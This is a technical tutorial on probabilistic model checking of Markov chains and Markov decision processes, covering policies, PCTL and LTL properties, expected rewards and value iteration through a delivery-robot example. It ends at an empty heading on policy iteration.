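# Probabilistic model checking of Markov chains and Markov decision processes

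## Markov chains, Markov decision processes and what it means to verify them

Probabilistic model checking uses a mathematical model of a system that behaves partly at random to compute how likely an event is, or how much of a resource such as time or energy a run of the system uses on average. Engineers have applied it to airbag controllers, cardiac pacemakers, wireless protocols and mobile robots. It generalises ordinary model checking, a technique for finding faults in hardware and software. In ordinary model checking, the engineer describes the system as a finite set of states with steps between them and writes down a property such as "no two threads ever hold the lock at once". A program then searches the states and steps to decide whether the property holds.

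A yes-or-no answer about a system with random behaviour is often correct but not useful. Suppose a radio link loses one message in a hundred, and the sender repeats each message until it receives an acknowledgement. An ordinary model checker reports that a message can fail to arrive, because in one possible run the link loses every copy. But the probability of ten losses in a row is only 10⁻²⁰, and the probability of losing every copy forever is zero. It is more useful to ask how likely failure is, or how long success takes. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues give two typical examples in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*: the probability that an airbag fails to deploy on demand, and the expected time a network protocol needs to send a packet. Answering such questions requires a model with numbers attached to its steps.

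### Markov chains

The simplest such model is the Markov chain. It consists of a set of states, an initial state and, for every pair of states s and t, a probability P(s, t) that the system moves to t when it is in s. For each s, these probabilities add up to 1. States can be given labels, such as "delivered" or "hazard", so that properties can refer to them.

The example is a small delivery robot that starts with a parcel and tries a short route through a busy corridor. It delivers the parcel with probability 0.8, has to turn back to the start with probability 0.1, and crashes with probability 0.1. "Delivered" and "crashed" are final states, which the robot never leaves once it enters them.

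A path is a sequence of states in which every step has positive probability. The probability of a finite path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so "start, start, delivered" has probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. In many chains every infinite path has probability zero, so adding up the probabilities of individual paths doesn't give the probability of a set of them. The standard construction therefore assigns probabilities directly to sets of infinite paths. The cylinder set of a finite path contains all the infinite paths that begin with it, and it gets the probability of that finite path. Measure theory gives exactly one way to extend this assignment to every set that can be built from cylinder sets by taking complements and countable unions, which includes all the events that people want to verify.

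"The robot ever delivers" is the union of the cylinder sets for delivery at the first attempt, at the second, and so on. These do not overlap, so their probabilities add:

0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1² × 0.8 + … = 0.8 / 0.9 ≈ 0.889.

Solving an equation gives the delivery probability x more quickly. A robot that has turned back is back where it started, so x = 0.8 + 0.1x, which gives 0.8/0.9 again. The expected number of attempts n, counting every attempt until the robot delivers or crashes, satisfies n = 1 + 0.1n, so n = 1/0.9 ≈ 1.111. A model with thousands of states has one such equation for each state, and solving them all is the main work of a probabilistic model checker.

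### Markov decision processes and policies

Now give the robot a second route, longer and quieter. It often has to turn back on this one but seldom crashes.

| Action at the start | Delivered | Back at the start | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| short | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| long | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

A Markov decision process (MDP), like a Markov chain, has a finite set of states, an initial state and labels. It also has a finite set of actions. Each action available in a state has a probability distribution over next states. At each step, an available action is chosen, and then the next state is drawn at random from that action's distribution. A path includes the actions as well as the states. A Markov chain is the special case with a single action in every state.

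The probability of delivery depends on both the table and the policy, which determines how often the robot takes each route. A policy is a function that takes the finite path so far and returns a probability distribution over the actions available in the path's last state. Other names for a policy are "strategy", "scheduler" and "adversary". A policy is memoryless if its choice depends only on the current state, and history-dependent if earlier parts of the path can affect it. It is deterministic if it always puts probability 1 on one action, and randomised otherwise.

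A policy turns an MDP into a Markov chain, called the induced chain, whose states are the finite paths of the MDP. The probability of moving from a path to the same path extended by action a and state s is the probability that the policy picks a times the probability that a leads to s. The cylinder construction then gives every event a probability under that policy. The induced chain is infinite, but for a memoryless policy it can be reduced to a chain on the states of the MDP. For a policy with finitely many memory settings, Forejt and colleagues show how to reduce it to a finite chain that tracks the memory setting, the latest action and the latest state.

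For the delivery robot the calculation with x works for each memoryless policy in turn:

| Policy | Delivery probability | Crash probability | Expected attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| always short | 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.889 | 0.111 | 1.111 |
| always long | 0.5/0.52 ≈ 0.962 | 0.038 | 1.923 |
| fair coin before each attempt | 0.65/0.71 ≈ 0.915 | 0.085 | 1.408 |

Verification means finding the minimum or maximum over all policies, including those with elaborate memories. In this example, the run eventually ends under any policy. If it ends on a short attempt, the probability of delivery is 8/9 (0.889); if it ends on a long one, the probability is 25/26 (0.962). The overall delivery probability is a weighted average of these two values, so "always short" gives the minimum and "always long" gives the maximum. Something similar holds in general. Baier, Hermanns and Katoen, in *The 10,000 Facets of MDP Model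 Checking*, cite the classical result that in every finite MDP some memoryless deterministic policy attains the maximum probability of reaching a set of target states.

A deadline changes this. Suppose the robot has only two attempts. Taking the short route twice delivers with probability 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. Taking the long route first and the short one second gives 0.5 + 0.48 × 0.8 = 0.884. No memoryless policy reaches 0.884, even one that chooses at random, because the right action depends on how many attempts are left. In *Probabilistic Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker show the same effect with a robot that must reach a goal on a six-square grid within three moves. In one square, the best policy goes east if two moves remain and west if only one does.

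### Choices without odds

The outcome of an attempt and the choice of a route are both things one may not know in advance, and it is tempting to model them the same way. The difference is that the outcome has odds. Trials supply them, or the design of a random number generator does. The choice of an action may have no odds at all, and the technical name for such a choice is nondeterminism. Forejt and colleagues list three places where it arises:

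- An unknown environment makes the choice, for instance an attacker.
- Several processes run in parallel, and a scheduler decides which of them moves next.
- The designers have left part of the system open, or it is too complicated to model in detail.

In a fourth case, the choice belongs to a controller that has not been built yet. The mathematics is the same, but the best policy matters here because the engineer picks the actions, whereas the worst policy matters when an attacker picks them.

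A modeller who lacks data and assumes equal odds can approve a design that fails its requirement. Suppose a door system in the building determines the robot's route, and the robot's designers don't know how it decides. The requirement is delivery with probability at least 0.9. If the designers model the door system as a fair coin, the probability is 0.915 and the design passes. If the doors always open onto the busy corridor, the probability is 0.889 and the design fails. The coin-flip model was a correct analysis of one policy out of infinitely many, but not one that violates the requirement. Katoen warns on a lecture slide in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*: "Nondeterminism is not the same as a uniform distribution!"

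Where records of the choices exist, the recorded frequencies belong in the model, which gives some force to the objection that assuming the worst case is paranoid. Without records, the assumed odds can determine which action is chosen, even if equal odds are meant as an honest expression of ignorance. *Nondeterministic vs. Probabilistic Models* gives a small example in which one action has the lowest expected cost if three possible circumstances have probabilities 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, and a different action does if they have probabilities 1/10, 4/5 and 1/10.

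A well-known error in distributed computing involved this point. In 1982 Michael Rabin published a randomised algorithm for mutual exclusion, the problem of letting several processes use a shared resource one at a time. Each competing process draws a lottery number (1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on up to a cap), and a process with the highest draw may enter the critical section, the stretch of code that uses the resource. Rabin claimed that a process competing against m − 1 others gets in with probability at least about 2/(3m), whatever order the scheduler runs them in. Lynch and Saias (1991), in *An Analysis of Rabin's Randomized Mutual Exclusion Algorithm*, showed that this claim is false, and that even a much weaker bound based on the total number of processes, instead of the number competing, fails. Both bounds fail even though the scheduler sees only which processes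 enter and leave the competition and the critical section, and not the draws. Kushilevitz and Rabin (1992), in *Randomized mutual exclusion algorithms revisited*, accepted the objection and explained that the scheduler can infer hidden values from what it observes, then time the steps to discriminate against a chosen process. They also repaired the algorithm.

An earlier analysis modelled the algorithm with Markov chains. Each scheduler induces its own distribution over runs, and Saias argues in *Proving Probabilistic Correctness Statements* that the analysis did not make the scheduler's influence on that distribution explicit.

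An MDP makes that dependence part of the model. *Randomised Mutual Exclusion (Rabin)*, a case study on the website of the widely used probabilistic model checker PRISM, treats the scheduler as the source of nondeterminism. With three processes the model has 27,766 states. Over all schedulers, the minimum probability that a process about to draw is the next to enter the critical section is 0. A scheduler can delay the process until another has drawn the highest possible number, 6, and if the delayed process then also draws a 6, the scheduler can let the other enter first. If the query covers only states in which no process yet holds a draw, the minimum rises to 0.237, close to the 2/9 ≈ 0.222 that Rabin's formula gives for three competitors. A scheduler that picked the next process uniformly at random would have hidden these results, because the processes run identical code and by symmetry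 each would get a third of the entries in the long run.

The zero needs careful interpretation, because a policy in an MDP sees the whole state, including the draws. PRISM's scheduler is therefore stronger than the one Rabin allowed, and the query also differs slightly from Rabin's property. For the weaker scheduler, the evidence is the proof by Lynch and Saias. In general, a worst case over all policies can be too pessimistic if the real scheduler or attacker cannot see the whole state. Partially observable MDPs address this by requiring the policy to act on observations that may not reveal the state, but they are much harder to analyse. Baier and colleagues note that many of the basic questions about them are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them in every case.

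### When the current state is not enough

The equation x = 0.8 + 0.1x relied on the Markov assumption, under which a robot that has turned back is no different from one that has just set out. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis state the assumption for chains in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*: the next state has the same distribution given the entire history as it does given the current state alone. Whether the assumption holds depends on what the modeller includes in the state.

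Suppose the robot's battery wears out. Its first two long trips go as in the table, but from the third on, the long route delivers with probability only 0.3 and ends in a crash with 0.22, while the chance of turning back stays at 0.48. The short route needs too little power to be affected. A robot that always takes the long route now delivers with probability

0.5 + 0.48 × (0.5 + 0.48 × 0.3/0.52) ≈ 0.873,

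which is less than the 0.889 of the short route. The ranking of the two policies has flipped, and the three-state model cannot show it.

Fitting that model to data does not fix the problem and can hide it. If a large log covered only runs in which the robot took the long route, pooling all the attempts would give a delivery rate of about 0.454 per attempt and a crash rate of 0.066. The resulting chain gives the correct overall probability of delivery, 0.873, but it gives the same probability for a robot that has already turned back twice, when the true figure is 0.577. Checking the overall success rate would therefore miss the error. A better test of the Markov assumption is to split the log by history and compare delivery rates. If the assumption held, first and third attempts would have the same rate, but here the rates are 0.5 and 0.3.

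The remedy is to put the relevant history into the state. "Start" becomes three states: start with two good long trips left, with one left, and with none. Each has fixed probabilities, so the Markov assumption holds again. In the new model, trying the long route twice and then taking the short one is a better plan than either fixed route, and delivers with probability 0.945. This plan is memoryless in the new model, although it depended on history in the old one. Baier and colleagues recount an early use of the same method, in the problem with which Richard Bellman introduced MDPs in 1957. A machine produces defective items and breaks down at random, depending for example on its age, and the number of items produced so far serves as the state.

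Each remembered quantity multiplies the number of states. A robot with 10,000 possible positions and 20 battery levels has 200,000 states, and adding five levels of tyre wear raises that to a million. In the PRISM model of Rabin's algorithm, where each extra process brings its own variables, the number of states grows from 27,766 for three processes to 27 million for five and 3.5 × 10¹⁵ for ten. Each battery level also needs its own delivery and crash rates, which must be estimated from only a fraction of the logged trips. Because wear is continuous, the modeller has to divide it into levels, and within a level the Markov assumption still holds only roughly.

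Continuous-time Markov chains add a random delay before each step, so queries can use seconds or hours instead of numbers of steps. The delays are exponentially distributed, which is a further Markov assumption. It implies that a component that has run for ten years is exactly as likely to fail in the next week as a new one.

### Origins

MDPs came from operations research, and computer scientists began to verify them in the 1980s, when randomised algorithms for concurrent systems were proving hard to get right. Vardi (1985), in *Automatic Verification of Probabilistic Concurrent Finite-State Programs*, used a model in which the next move is random in some states and chosen by a scheduler in the others. A program was correct if it satisfied its specification with probability 1 under every scheduler. From 1988, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis determined the complexity of deciding this. Their algorithm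 for concurrent programs takes time quadratic in the size of the program but doubly exponential in the length of the specification, which they considered acceptable because programs tend to be large and specifications short. For programs without a scheduler, they could also compute the exact probability of satisfying the specification. Hansson and Jonsson then introduced PCTL, a logic for including bounds such as "with probability at least 0.98" in the specification, and gave algorithms for checking it on Markov chains. Bianco and de Alfaro extended the approach to MDPs in 1995. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), who survey the field's applications in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, connect these logics with a change of purpose, from establishing that randomised algorithms are correct to newer motivations that included the performance and reliability of computer networks.

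## Stating probabilistic properties: PCTL, LTL and expected rewards

Before a program can check a requirement like "the robot should deliver reliably", the requirement must specify how reliably, how soon, and who chooses the route. Temporal logics are small formal languages for writing requirements this precisely. The two main ones in probabilistic model checking are PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic) and LTL (linear temporal logic).

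### PCTL and the reward operator

PCTL has state formulas, which are true or false in a state, and path formulas, which are true or false of an infinite path. With *a* standing for any label, the state formulas Φ are

Φ ::= true | *a* | ¬Φ | Φ ∧ Φ | P⋈p [φ]

where ⋈ is one of <, ≤, ≥ and >, p is a number between 0 and 1, and φ is a path formula:

φ ::= X Φ | Φ U Φ | Φ U≤k Φ

- X Φ ("next") is true of a path if its second state satisfies Φ.
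- Φ₁ U Φ₂ ("until") is true if some state on the path satisfies Φ₂ and every earlier state satisfies Φ₁.
- Φ₁ U≤k Φ₂ ("bounded until") is true if, in addition, the Φ₂-state comes within the first k steps.

Two common abbreviations are F Φ ("eventually Φ"), which stands for true U Φ, and G Φ ("always Φ"), which means that every state on the path satisfies Φ. On a Markov chain, P≥p [φ] is true in a state if the paths from that state that satisfy φ have a total probability of at least p.

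Properties about expected rewards use another operator, R. A reward structure assigns a non-negative number to each state and action, and R≤q [F Φ] is true if the expected total reward collected before reaching a Φ-state is at most q. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) also uses totals over a fixed number of steps. For example, if a robot receives a reward of 1 for each visit to a hazard, R≤1.5 [C≤20] requires it to make at most 1.5 such visits on average in its first 20 steps.

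Here are four requirements for the delivery robot. Each attempt is one step and earns a reward of 1.

| Requirement | Formula | Value that decides it | True at the start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It delivers with probability at least 0.95 | P≥0.95 [F delivered] | minimum 0.889 | no |
| It delivers within three attempts with probability at least 0.85 | P≥0.85 [F≤3 delivered] | minimum 0.855 | yes |
| It crashes with probability at most 0.15 | P≤0.15 [F crashed] | maximum 0.111 | yes |
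| A run takes at most 1.5 attempts on average | R≤1.5 [F (delivered ∨ crashed)] | maximum 1.923 | no |

### Every policy or some policy

By convention, the PCTL formula P⋈p [φ] is true in a state of an MDP only if the bound holds under every policy. A lower bound therefore applies to the minimum probability over all policies, and an upper bound to the maximum. For the robot, "delivery with probability at least 0.95" is false because the policy "always short" achieves only 0.889, even though "always long" achieves 0.962.

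The opposite formula, P<0.95 [F delivered], is also false, because the policy "always long" violates it. On a Markov chain, exactly one of the two formulas would be true. So a "false" result for an MDP means only that some policy violates the bound. We can therefore write ¬P<0.95 [F delivered] to state that at least one policy delivers with probability 0.95 or more, which is true here.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks that a formula holds under all policies, from synthesis, which looks for one policy under which it holds. The robot's designers need verification if the building's doors determine the route. If they are still writing the controller that chooses it, they need synthesis, and the policy "always long" is a solution.

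The probability itself is often more useful than a yes-or-no answer. The PRISM manual page *The P operator* describes the queries P=? for Markov chains and Pmin=? and Pmax=? for MDPs. For the robot, Pmin=? [F delivered] returns 0.889 and Pmax=? [F delivered] returns 0.962. Comparing any threshold with these two values is enough to decide both verification and synthesis. PRISM can also output a policy that attains the optimum. The R operator has the same query forms.

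The convention can confuse a user who adds a second requirement. According to PRISM's *Property Specification*, P<0.01 [F error] on its own must hold for all policies, but inside `multi(...)`, which combines several objectives, it need only hold by default for one policy that also meets the other objectives.

### Checking a formula from the inside out

To check a PCTL formula, a model checker starts with the innermost subformulas and works outwards. For each subformula, it computes the set of states that satisfy it.

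The robot with the wearing battery makes a good small example. Its start state comes in three versions, s₂, s₁ and s₀, named after the number of good long trips left. A long trip that turns back takes the robot from s₂ to s₁ or from s₁ to s₀, and from s₀ a long trip crashes with probability 0.22 instead of 0.02. Suppose the requirement is that, with probability at least 0.7, the robot delivers without first entering a state where the next attempt could crash with probability above 0.15:

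P≥0.7 [ P≤0.15 [X crashed] U delivered ]

1. The program looks up the labels "crashed" and "delivered".
2. For P≤0.15 [X crashed] it takes the largest probability, over the available actions, of crashing in the next step. This is 0.1 in s₂ and s₁, 0.22 in s₀, 0 in the delivered state and 1 in the crashed state, which the robot never leaves. The satisfying states are s₂, s₁ and "delivered". The program gives them a new label, say "calm".
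3. What remains is P≥0.7 [calm U delivered], a formula without nesting. The program computes the minimum probability of reaching "delivered" through calm states only. From s₀ it is 0, because s₀ is not calm. From s₁ it is 0.5, by the long route. From s₂ it is 0.5 + 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.74, again by the long route.
4. Comparing these values with 0.7 leaves s₂ and "delivered". A robot with a fresh battery starts in s₂, so it meets the requirement.

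In a large model, step 3 takes most of the time.

The example also shows how nested operators can mislead. Each P has its own quantifier over policies, so s₀ fails the inner test because of the long route, even if the robot would take the short route from there. Consider the plan of two long trips followed by short ones. Under this plan, the chance of crashing in the next attempt never exceeds 0.1, and the robot delivers with probability 0.945. The plan's probability under the nested formula is only 0.74, because every run through s₀ counts as a failure. When the until-formula is evaluated on the plan's own induced chain, its probability is 0.945. Designers who care about the risk under the plan in use should evaluate the formula on the induced chain, but searching for a plan in this sense is harder, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues leave nested operators out of their definition of synthesis.

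### What LTL adds and what it loses

PCTL allows only one temporal operator inside each P, whereas LTL path formulas can combine X, U, negation and conjunction freely. Placing a single P around the whole LTL formula turns it into a statement about probability.

Suppose the robot must visit both the mailroom and the lab, in either order, with probability at least 0.9. With LTL this is P≥0.9 [F mailroom ∧ F lab]. PCTL has no equivalent. Its conjunction P≥0.9 [F mailroom] ∧ P≥0.9 [F lab] is weaker: if 80% of runs visit both rooms, 10% only the mailroom and 10% only the lab, then each half is true although only 80% of runs do the whole job. Nesting does not help either. If the robot passes through the same hallway between visits, any PCTL subformula has one fixed truth value in that hallway, whether or not the robot has already been to the mailroom. (For probability 1 the difficulty disappears,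 because two events that each have probability 1 also have probability 1 together.)

*PCTL Expressiveness* (Katoen, 2011) shows that on finite Markov chains, PCTL can express "infinitely often *a*" with any probability bound, even though the LTL formula, G F *a*, uses two temporal operators. A run of a finite chain almost surely enters a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting, so the PCTL formula only needs to bound the probability of entering such a set that contains an *a*-state.

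In the other direction, LTL cannot see when a run's fate is decided. Imagine two fleets of robots. In fleet A, every robot that reaches the first corner has a 0.1 chance of breaking a wheel there and crashing. In fleet B, one robot in ten leaves the depot with a cracked wheel that is certain to break at that corner, and the others are sound. The only label is "crashed". One run in ten crashes at the corner in either fleet, so every LTL formula has the same probability in both. The PCTL formula

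P>0 [F (¬crashed ∧ P≥1 [X crashed])]

means that a robot can get into a state where it has not crashed yet but is certain to do so in the next step. It is true of fleet B and false of fleet A. For the operator this matters a good deal, because inspecting the wheels before departure would prevent the crashes in fleet B and none of those in fleet A.

In logic without probabilities, the textbook example of this gap is the property "it is always possible to reach a goal state", which Mike Gordon's lecture slides prove LTL cannot express. An LTL formula that is true of all paths stays true if some paths are removed, but removing paths can remove the only way to the goal. The example does not carry over to finite Markov chains. There, it is always possible to reach the goal exactly when the run reaches it infinitely often with probability 1, which P≥1 [G F goal] expresses.

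The logics also differ in cost:

| Logic | Markov chain | MDP |
|---|---|---|
| PCTL | polynomial in the model, linear in the formula | polynomial in the model, linear in the formula |
| LTL | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

*Real-time and Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (2010) notes that nondeterminism does not raise the complexity of PCTL model checking in the size of the model. Bounded operators do add a factor, since a deadline of k steps takes k rounds of calculation. The LTL results appear in *Lazy Probabilistic Model Checking without Determinisation* (2013). PSPACE-complete problems need only polynomial memory, but all known algorithms for them can take exponential time. For a 2EXPTIME-complete problem, doubly exponential time is unavoidable in the worst case. The usual method translates the formula into a deterministic automaton, whose size can grow doubly exponentially with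 the formula. For Markov chains, *Linear-Time Model Checking Branching Processes* (2021) avoids this growth and reaches the PSPACE bound by using a less restrictive kind of automaton. For a fixed LTL formula, the time is still polynomial in the size of the model.

### Probability 1 is not certainty

Under every policy, the delivery robot eventually delivers or crashes with probability 1. The model also contains a path on which the robot turns back forever, but that path has probability zero. In PRISM, P≥1 [F (delivered ∨ crashed)] is therefore true, but A [F (delivered ∨ crashed)] is false, because PRISM's *Non-probabilistic Properties* defines A as "all paths".

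The distinction disappears for "always" properties. If a path violates G Φ, it does so after finitely many steps, and that finite prefix has positive probability. So P≥1 [G ¬crashed] is true exactly when no path leads to a crash. By the same reasoning, P>0 [F crashed] is true on a Markov chain exactly when some path leads to a crash. In an MDP, one such path is not enough, because another policy may avoid the crash.

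In a finite chain, whether a run reaches a target with probability 1 depends only on which transitions exist, not on their exact probabilities. In an infinite chain, the exact probabilities can matter too. Katoen uses the example of a chain whose states form an infinite line, where each step moves away from the target with probability p and towards it with probability 1 − p. The probability of reaching the target is 1 if p is at most 1/2 and less than 1 if p is larger.

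### Conditional probabilities

On a Markov chain, the probability that a parcel arrived at the first attempt, given that it arrived at all, is the ratio of two ordinary queries, P=? [F≤1 delivered] / P=? [F delivered]. This ratio is 0.8/0.889 = 0.9 for "always short" and 0.5/0.962 = 0.52 for "always long".

For an MDP, dividing one maximum by the other gives a wrong answer because the two maxima belong to different policies. Pmax=? is 0.8 for the numerator and 0.962 for the denominator, so the ratio is 0.832, yet "always short" achieves a conditional probability of 0.9. Baier and colleagues describe a fix for conditions of the form "the run reaches A". They add a transition back to the initial state from every state where a policy can rule out reaching A, so that runs that fail the condition start again. In the robot's case, a crashed robot returns to the start, and its next attempt counts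 as a first attempt. The ordinary maximum in the altered model is 0.9, the correct conditional maximum.

### Budgets, averages and rare disasters

Suppose a short trip uses 1 unit of energy and a long trip 3, and the robot has to deliver within a fixed budget. Let pᵢ be the best probability of delivery with i units left, so that p₀ = 0. For i ≥ 1, pᵢ is the larger of 0.8 + 0.1 × pᵢ₋₁ for the short route and, if i is at least 3, 0.5 + 0.48 × pᵢ₋₃ for the long one. This gives p₄ ≈ 0.889, with a short trip first, and p₅ ≈ 0.922, with a long trip first, so the best policy must keep track of the energy left. The table of values has a row for every possible budget, and Baier and colleagues note that the problem is PSPACE-hard even for MDPs without loops.

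The same table also shows how large a budget the robot needs to deliver with a given probability. This is an example of a quantile query, which finds the smallest bound within which a run reaches the target with at least a given probability. Ummels and Baier (2013) study these queries in *Computing Quantiles in Markov Reward Models*. Under the best policy, the robot needs 5 units to deliver with probability at least 0.9. Under "always short", no budget is enough, because the robot delivers with probability at most 0.889.

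Expected rewards need care when the target may never be reached. The expected number of attempts until delivery, R=? [F delivered], is infinite under every policy of the delivery robot, because the robot sometimes crashes whichever policy it follows. PRISM's developers chose this definition because, if the reward is time, a run that never reaches the goal keeps accumulating it. Changing the target to "delivered or crashed", as in the last row of the table of requirements, gives a finite number. But a crash then ends the count early, so minimising this expectation selects "always short", the policy with the most frequent crashes, which averages 1.111 attempts.

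Even with a harmless target, an average can conceal a rare but very bad outcome. Suppose one route always takes 10 minutes, while another takes 9 minutes with probability 0.999 and 1,009 minutes with probability 0.001. Both take 10 minutes on average, so both satisfy R≤10. The 99% quantile is misleading here because it makes the risky route look better, at 9 minutes compared with 10 for the steady one.

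Conditional value-at-risk averages over the worst cases instead of giving only the quantile where they begin. For the worst 1% of runs, it is 10 minutes on the steady route and 109 minutes on the risky route, where a tenth of those runs take 1,009 minutes and the rest take 9. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Křetínský and Meggendorfer, 2018) analyses this measure for Markov chains and MDPs. It also combines the measure with bounds on the expectation and on quantiles, so a designer can require a low average and a tolerable worst 1% from the same policy.

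## Computing reachability probabilities and expected rewards

To answer most of the queries above, a model checker computes either the maximum or minimum probability of reaching a set of target states, or the maximum or minimum expected reward collected on the way. Until-formulas also reduce to reachability. For "calm U delivered", the model checker makes every state that is neither calm nor delivered absorbing, then computes the probability of reaching "delivered". It starts with graph searches and does arithmetic only for states whose values the searches don't determine.

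### States with probability 0 or 1

Four searches find the states whose maximum or minimum probability is exactly 0 or 1, using only the pattern of transitions:

- **Maximum 0.** Search backwards from the target along the transitions of all actions. A state that the search never meets cannot reach the target under any policy.
- **Minimum 0.** Start with the target set and keep adding states in which every action has some chance of leading into the set. Each state left over has an action that stays outside, so a policy can avoid the target forever.
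- **Minimum 1.** Search backwards from the states with minimum 0, without passing through the target. A state that this search never meets reaches the target with probability 1 under every policy.
- **Maximum 1.** Treat all states as candidates. Drop the candidates that cannot reach the target, delete every action that might lead to a dropped state, and repeat until nothing changes.

The last search is the least obvious. *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*, by Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, gives an example in which a player can take a slow route or a risky one. The slow route leaves the player at the start with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a state T. From T the player reaches the goal with probability 0.8 and a state B with probability 0.2. In B the player can go back to the start or gamble on a move that ends in the goal or in a dead end, with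 probability 0.5 each. The search drops the dead end and then deletes the gamble. Every remaining state can still reach the goal, so the maximum probability is 1 in all of them. In the delivery robot example, both routes might end in a crash, so the search deletes both and drops the start state. The maximum probability from the start is therefore below 1 and has to be calculated.

These searches are usually much faster than the numerical work, and their results are exact. Exactness matters for a requirement such as P≥1 [F goal], which a numerical method could wrongly reject after computing 0.999999.

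For expected rewards, the graph searches identify the states where the value is infinite. PRISM assigns infinite reward to a run that never reaches the target, so the maximum expected reward is finite only in states where the minimum probability of reaching the target is 1. The minimum expected reward is finite only in states where the maximum probability of reaching the target is 1.

### The Bellman equations and value iteration

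Write P(s, a, t) for the probability that action a leads from state s to state t, and x(s) for the unknown maximum probability of reaching the target from s. The searches have already fixed x(s) at 1 or 0 in some states. Every other state has a Bellman equation:

x(s) = maxₐ Σₜ P(s, a, t) · x(t)

For the minimum probability, min replaces max. For expected rewards, x(s) is 0 in target states, and elsewhere the equation includes the reward r(s, a) of the current step:

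x(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + Σₜ P(s, a, t) · x(t) ]

The delivery robot has one open state and so one equation, x = max(0.8 + 0.1x, 0.5 + 0.48x). Value iteration solves such equations by starting with 0 in every open state and repeatedly replacing the estimates with the right-hand sides:

| Update | Short route | Long route | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.884 | 0.884 |
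| 3 | 0.888 | 0.924 | 0.924 |
| 4 | 0.892 | 0.944 | 0.944 |

The estimates converge to 0.5/0.52 ≈ 0.962, and from the second update on, each update reduces the error to 48% of its previous value. The best action changes from short to long at the second update. While the estimate is 0, the possibility of turning back adds nothing to a route's value, so the route with the higher immediate chance of success is better. The long route becomes better once the estimate exceeds 0.3/0.38 ≈ 0.789.

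The estimate after k updates is also the highest probability of delivery within k attempts. The 0.884 in the second row is therefore the robot's highest probability of delivery with a two-attempt deadline.

In larger models the order of the updates matters. The Gauss–Seidel variant uses each new estimate immediately instead of waiting for the round to finish. Topological methods split the model into groups of states that can all reach one another, and solve these groups in reverse order, starting with those a run reaches last. In the model of the robot with the wearing battery, each of the three start states forms its own group. The state with no good long trips left has value 0.889, achieved by taking the short route. The state with one left has value 0.5 + 0.48 × 0.889 ≈ 0.927, and the state with two has value 0.5 + 0.48 × 0.927 ≈ 0.945. Simple rules for deciding when to stop iterating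 within a group can give wrong answers.

### The least solution and end components

The robot's equation has only one solution, but other models have many. Suppose the robot stands at a locked door and has a code that works with probability 0.5. A wrong code locks the door for good. The robot can enter the code or wait, for as long as it likes. The maximum probability p of getting through satisfies

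p = max(p, 0.5),

and so does every number from 0.5 to 1. The right answer is 0.5, since waiting never opens the door.

The correct value is always the least non-negative solution. If value iteration starts from 0, the estimate in each state after k updates is the maximum probability, over all policies, of reaching the target within k steps. Any run that reaches the target does so after finitely many steps, so the estimates rise towards the maximum probability of ever reaching it, and this limit solves the equations. For any other non-negative solution y, the estimates start at or below y. Updates preserve the order between two sets of estimates and leave y unchanged, so the estimates and their limit never exceed y.

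At the door, value iteration from 0 gives 0.5 at the first update and stays there. If it starts from the upper bound 1 instead, it stays at 1.

The cause is that the robot can wait at the door forever. An end component is a set of states, with at least one action chosen for each, such that the chosen actions never lead out of the set and every state in it can reach every other through them. A policy can therefore stay inside forever while visiting all of its states. The door with the action "wait" is an end component. The delivery robot often returns to its start state, but that state is not an end component because the robot might deliver or crash on either route.

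End components can also arise without waiting. Suppose the robot can walk between a lobby and a hallway, each with its own door. The lobby code works with probability 0.5 and the hallway code with probability 0.7, and a wrong code again ends the attempt. The equations are x = max(y, 0.5) for the lobby and y = max(x, 0.7) for the hallway. They hold whenever x = y ≥ 0.7. Both true values are 0.7, since the robot can walk to the hallway door before trying a code.

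For the same reason, all states in an end component outside the target have the same maximum probability. A model checker can therefore merge each maximal end component (one not contained in a larger one) into a single state and keep only the actions that might lead out of it. Hartmanns and colleagues explain that, after this step, every run almost surely reaches the target or a state with value 0, and the equations have a single solution. Merging the lobby and hallway leaves x = max(0.5, 0.7).

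Computing minimum probabilities doesn't require merging end components. From any state in an end component outside the target, a policy can stay in that component forever and never reach the target, so the search for states with minimum probability 0 has already found these states.

Value iteration can underestimate minimum expected rewards when some actions have reward 0. Suppose that in some state we can either wait, with reward 0, or take a step with reward 1 that is certain to reach the target. The minimum expected reward n satisfies n = min(n, 1), which holds for every n from 0 to 1. The correct value is 1, because waiting forever never reaches the target and so counts as infinite reward. Value iteration from 0 stays at 0, the least solution. Merging zero-reward end components removes the waiting action and corrects the error. If waiting has reward 1 per step, the equation becomes n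 = min(1 + n, 1), whose only solution is n = 1.

### Why memoryless deterministic policies suffice

For reachability, history does not affect what remains to be done. A robot at the start still has to make its delivery, however many times it has turned back. Randomising does not help either, because a weighted average of several actions' values cannot exceed the best of them. These observations do not quite prove that an optimal policy can do without history and randomisation, because a policy must also not postpone progress forever.

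The minimum is the easier case. Let x be the least solution, and suppose we fix an action in each state that attains the minimum on the right-hand side. Then x also solves the equations of the induced chain. The chain's reachability probabilities are the least solution of those equations, so they are at most x. No policy, even one with memory, can achieve probabilities below x, because x is the limit of the minimum probabilities within k steps as k grows. The fixed actions are therefore optimal.

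The same method can fail for the maximum. At the locked door, waiting and entering the code both attain the value 0.5, but a policy that always waits has probability 0 of reaching the target. We can instead choose, among the actions that attain the maximum, one that might bring the run closer to the target. Such an action always exists where x is positive. If the best actions in some group of states could not lead to the target, we could lower all of that group's values by the same small percentage and still have a solution, so x would not be the least solution. Under the resulting policy, a run almost surely reaches the target or a state with value 0, and it reaches the target with probability x.

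### Policy iteration and linear programming

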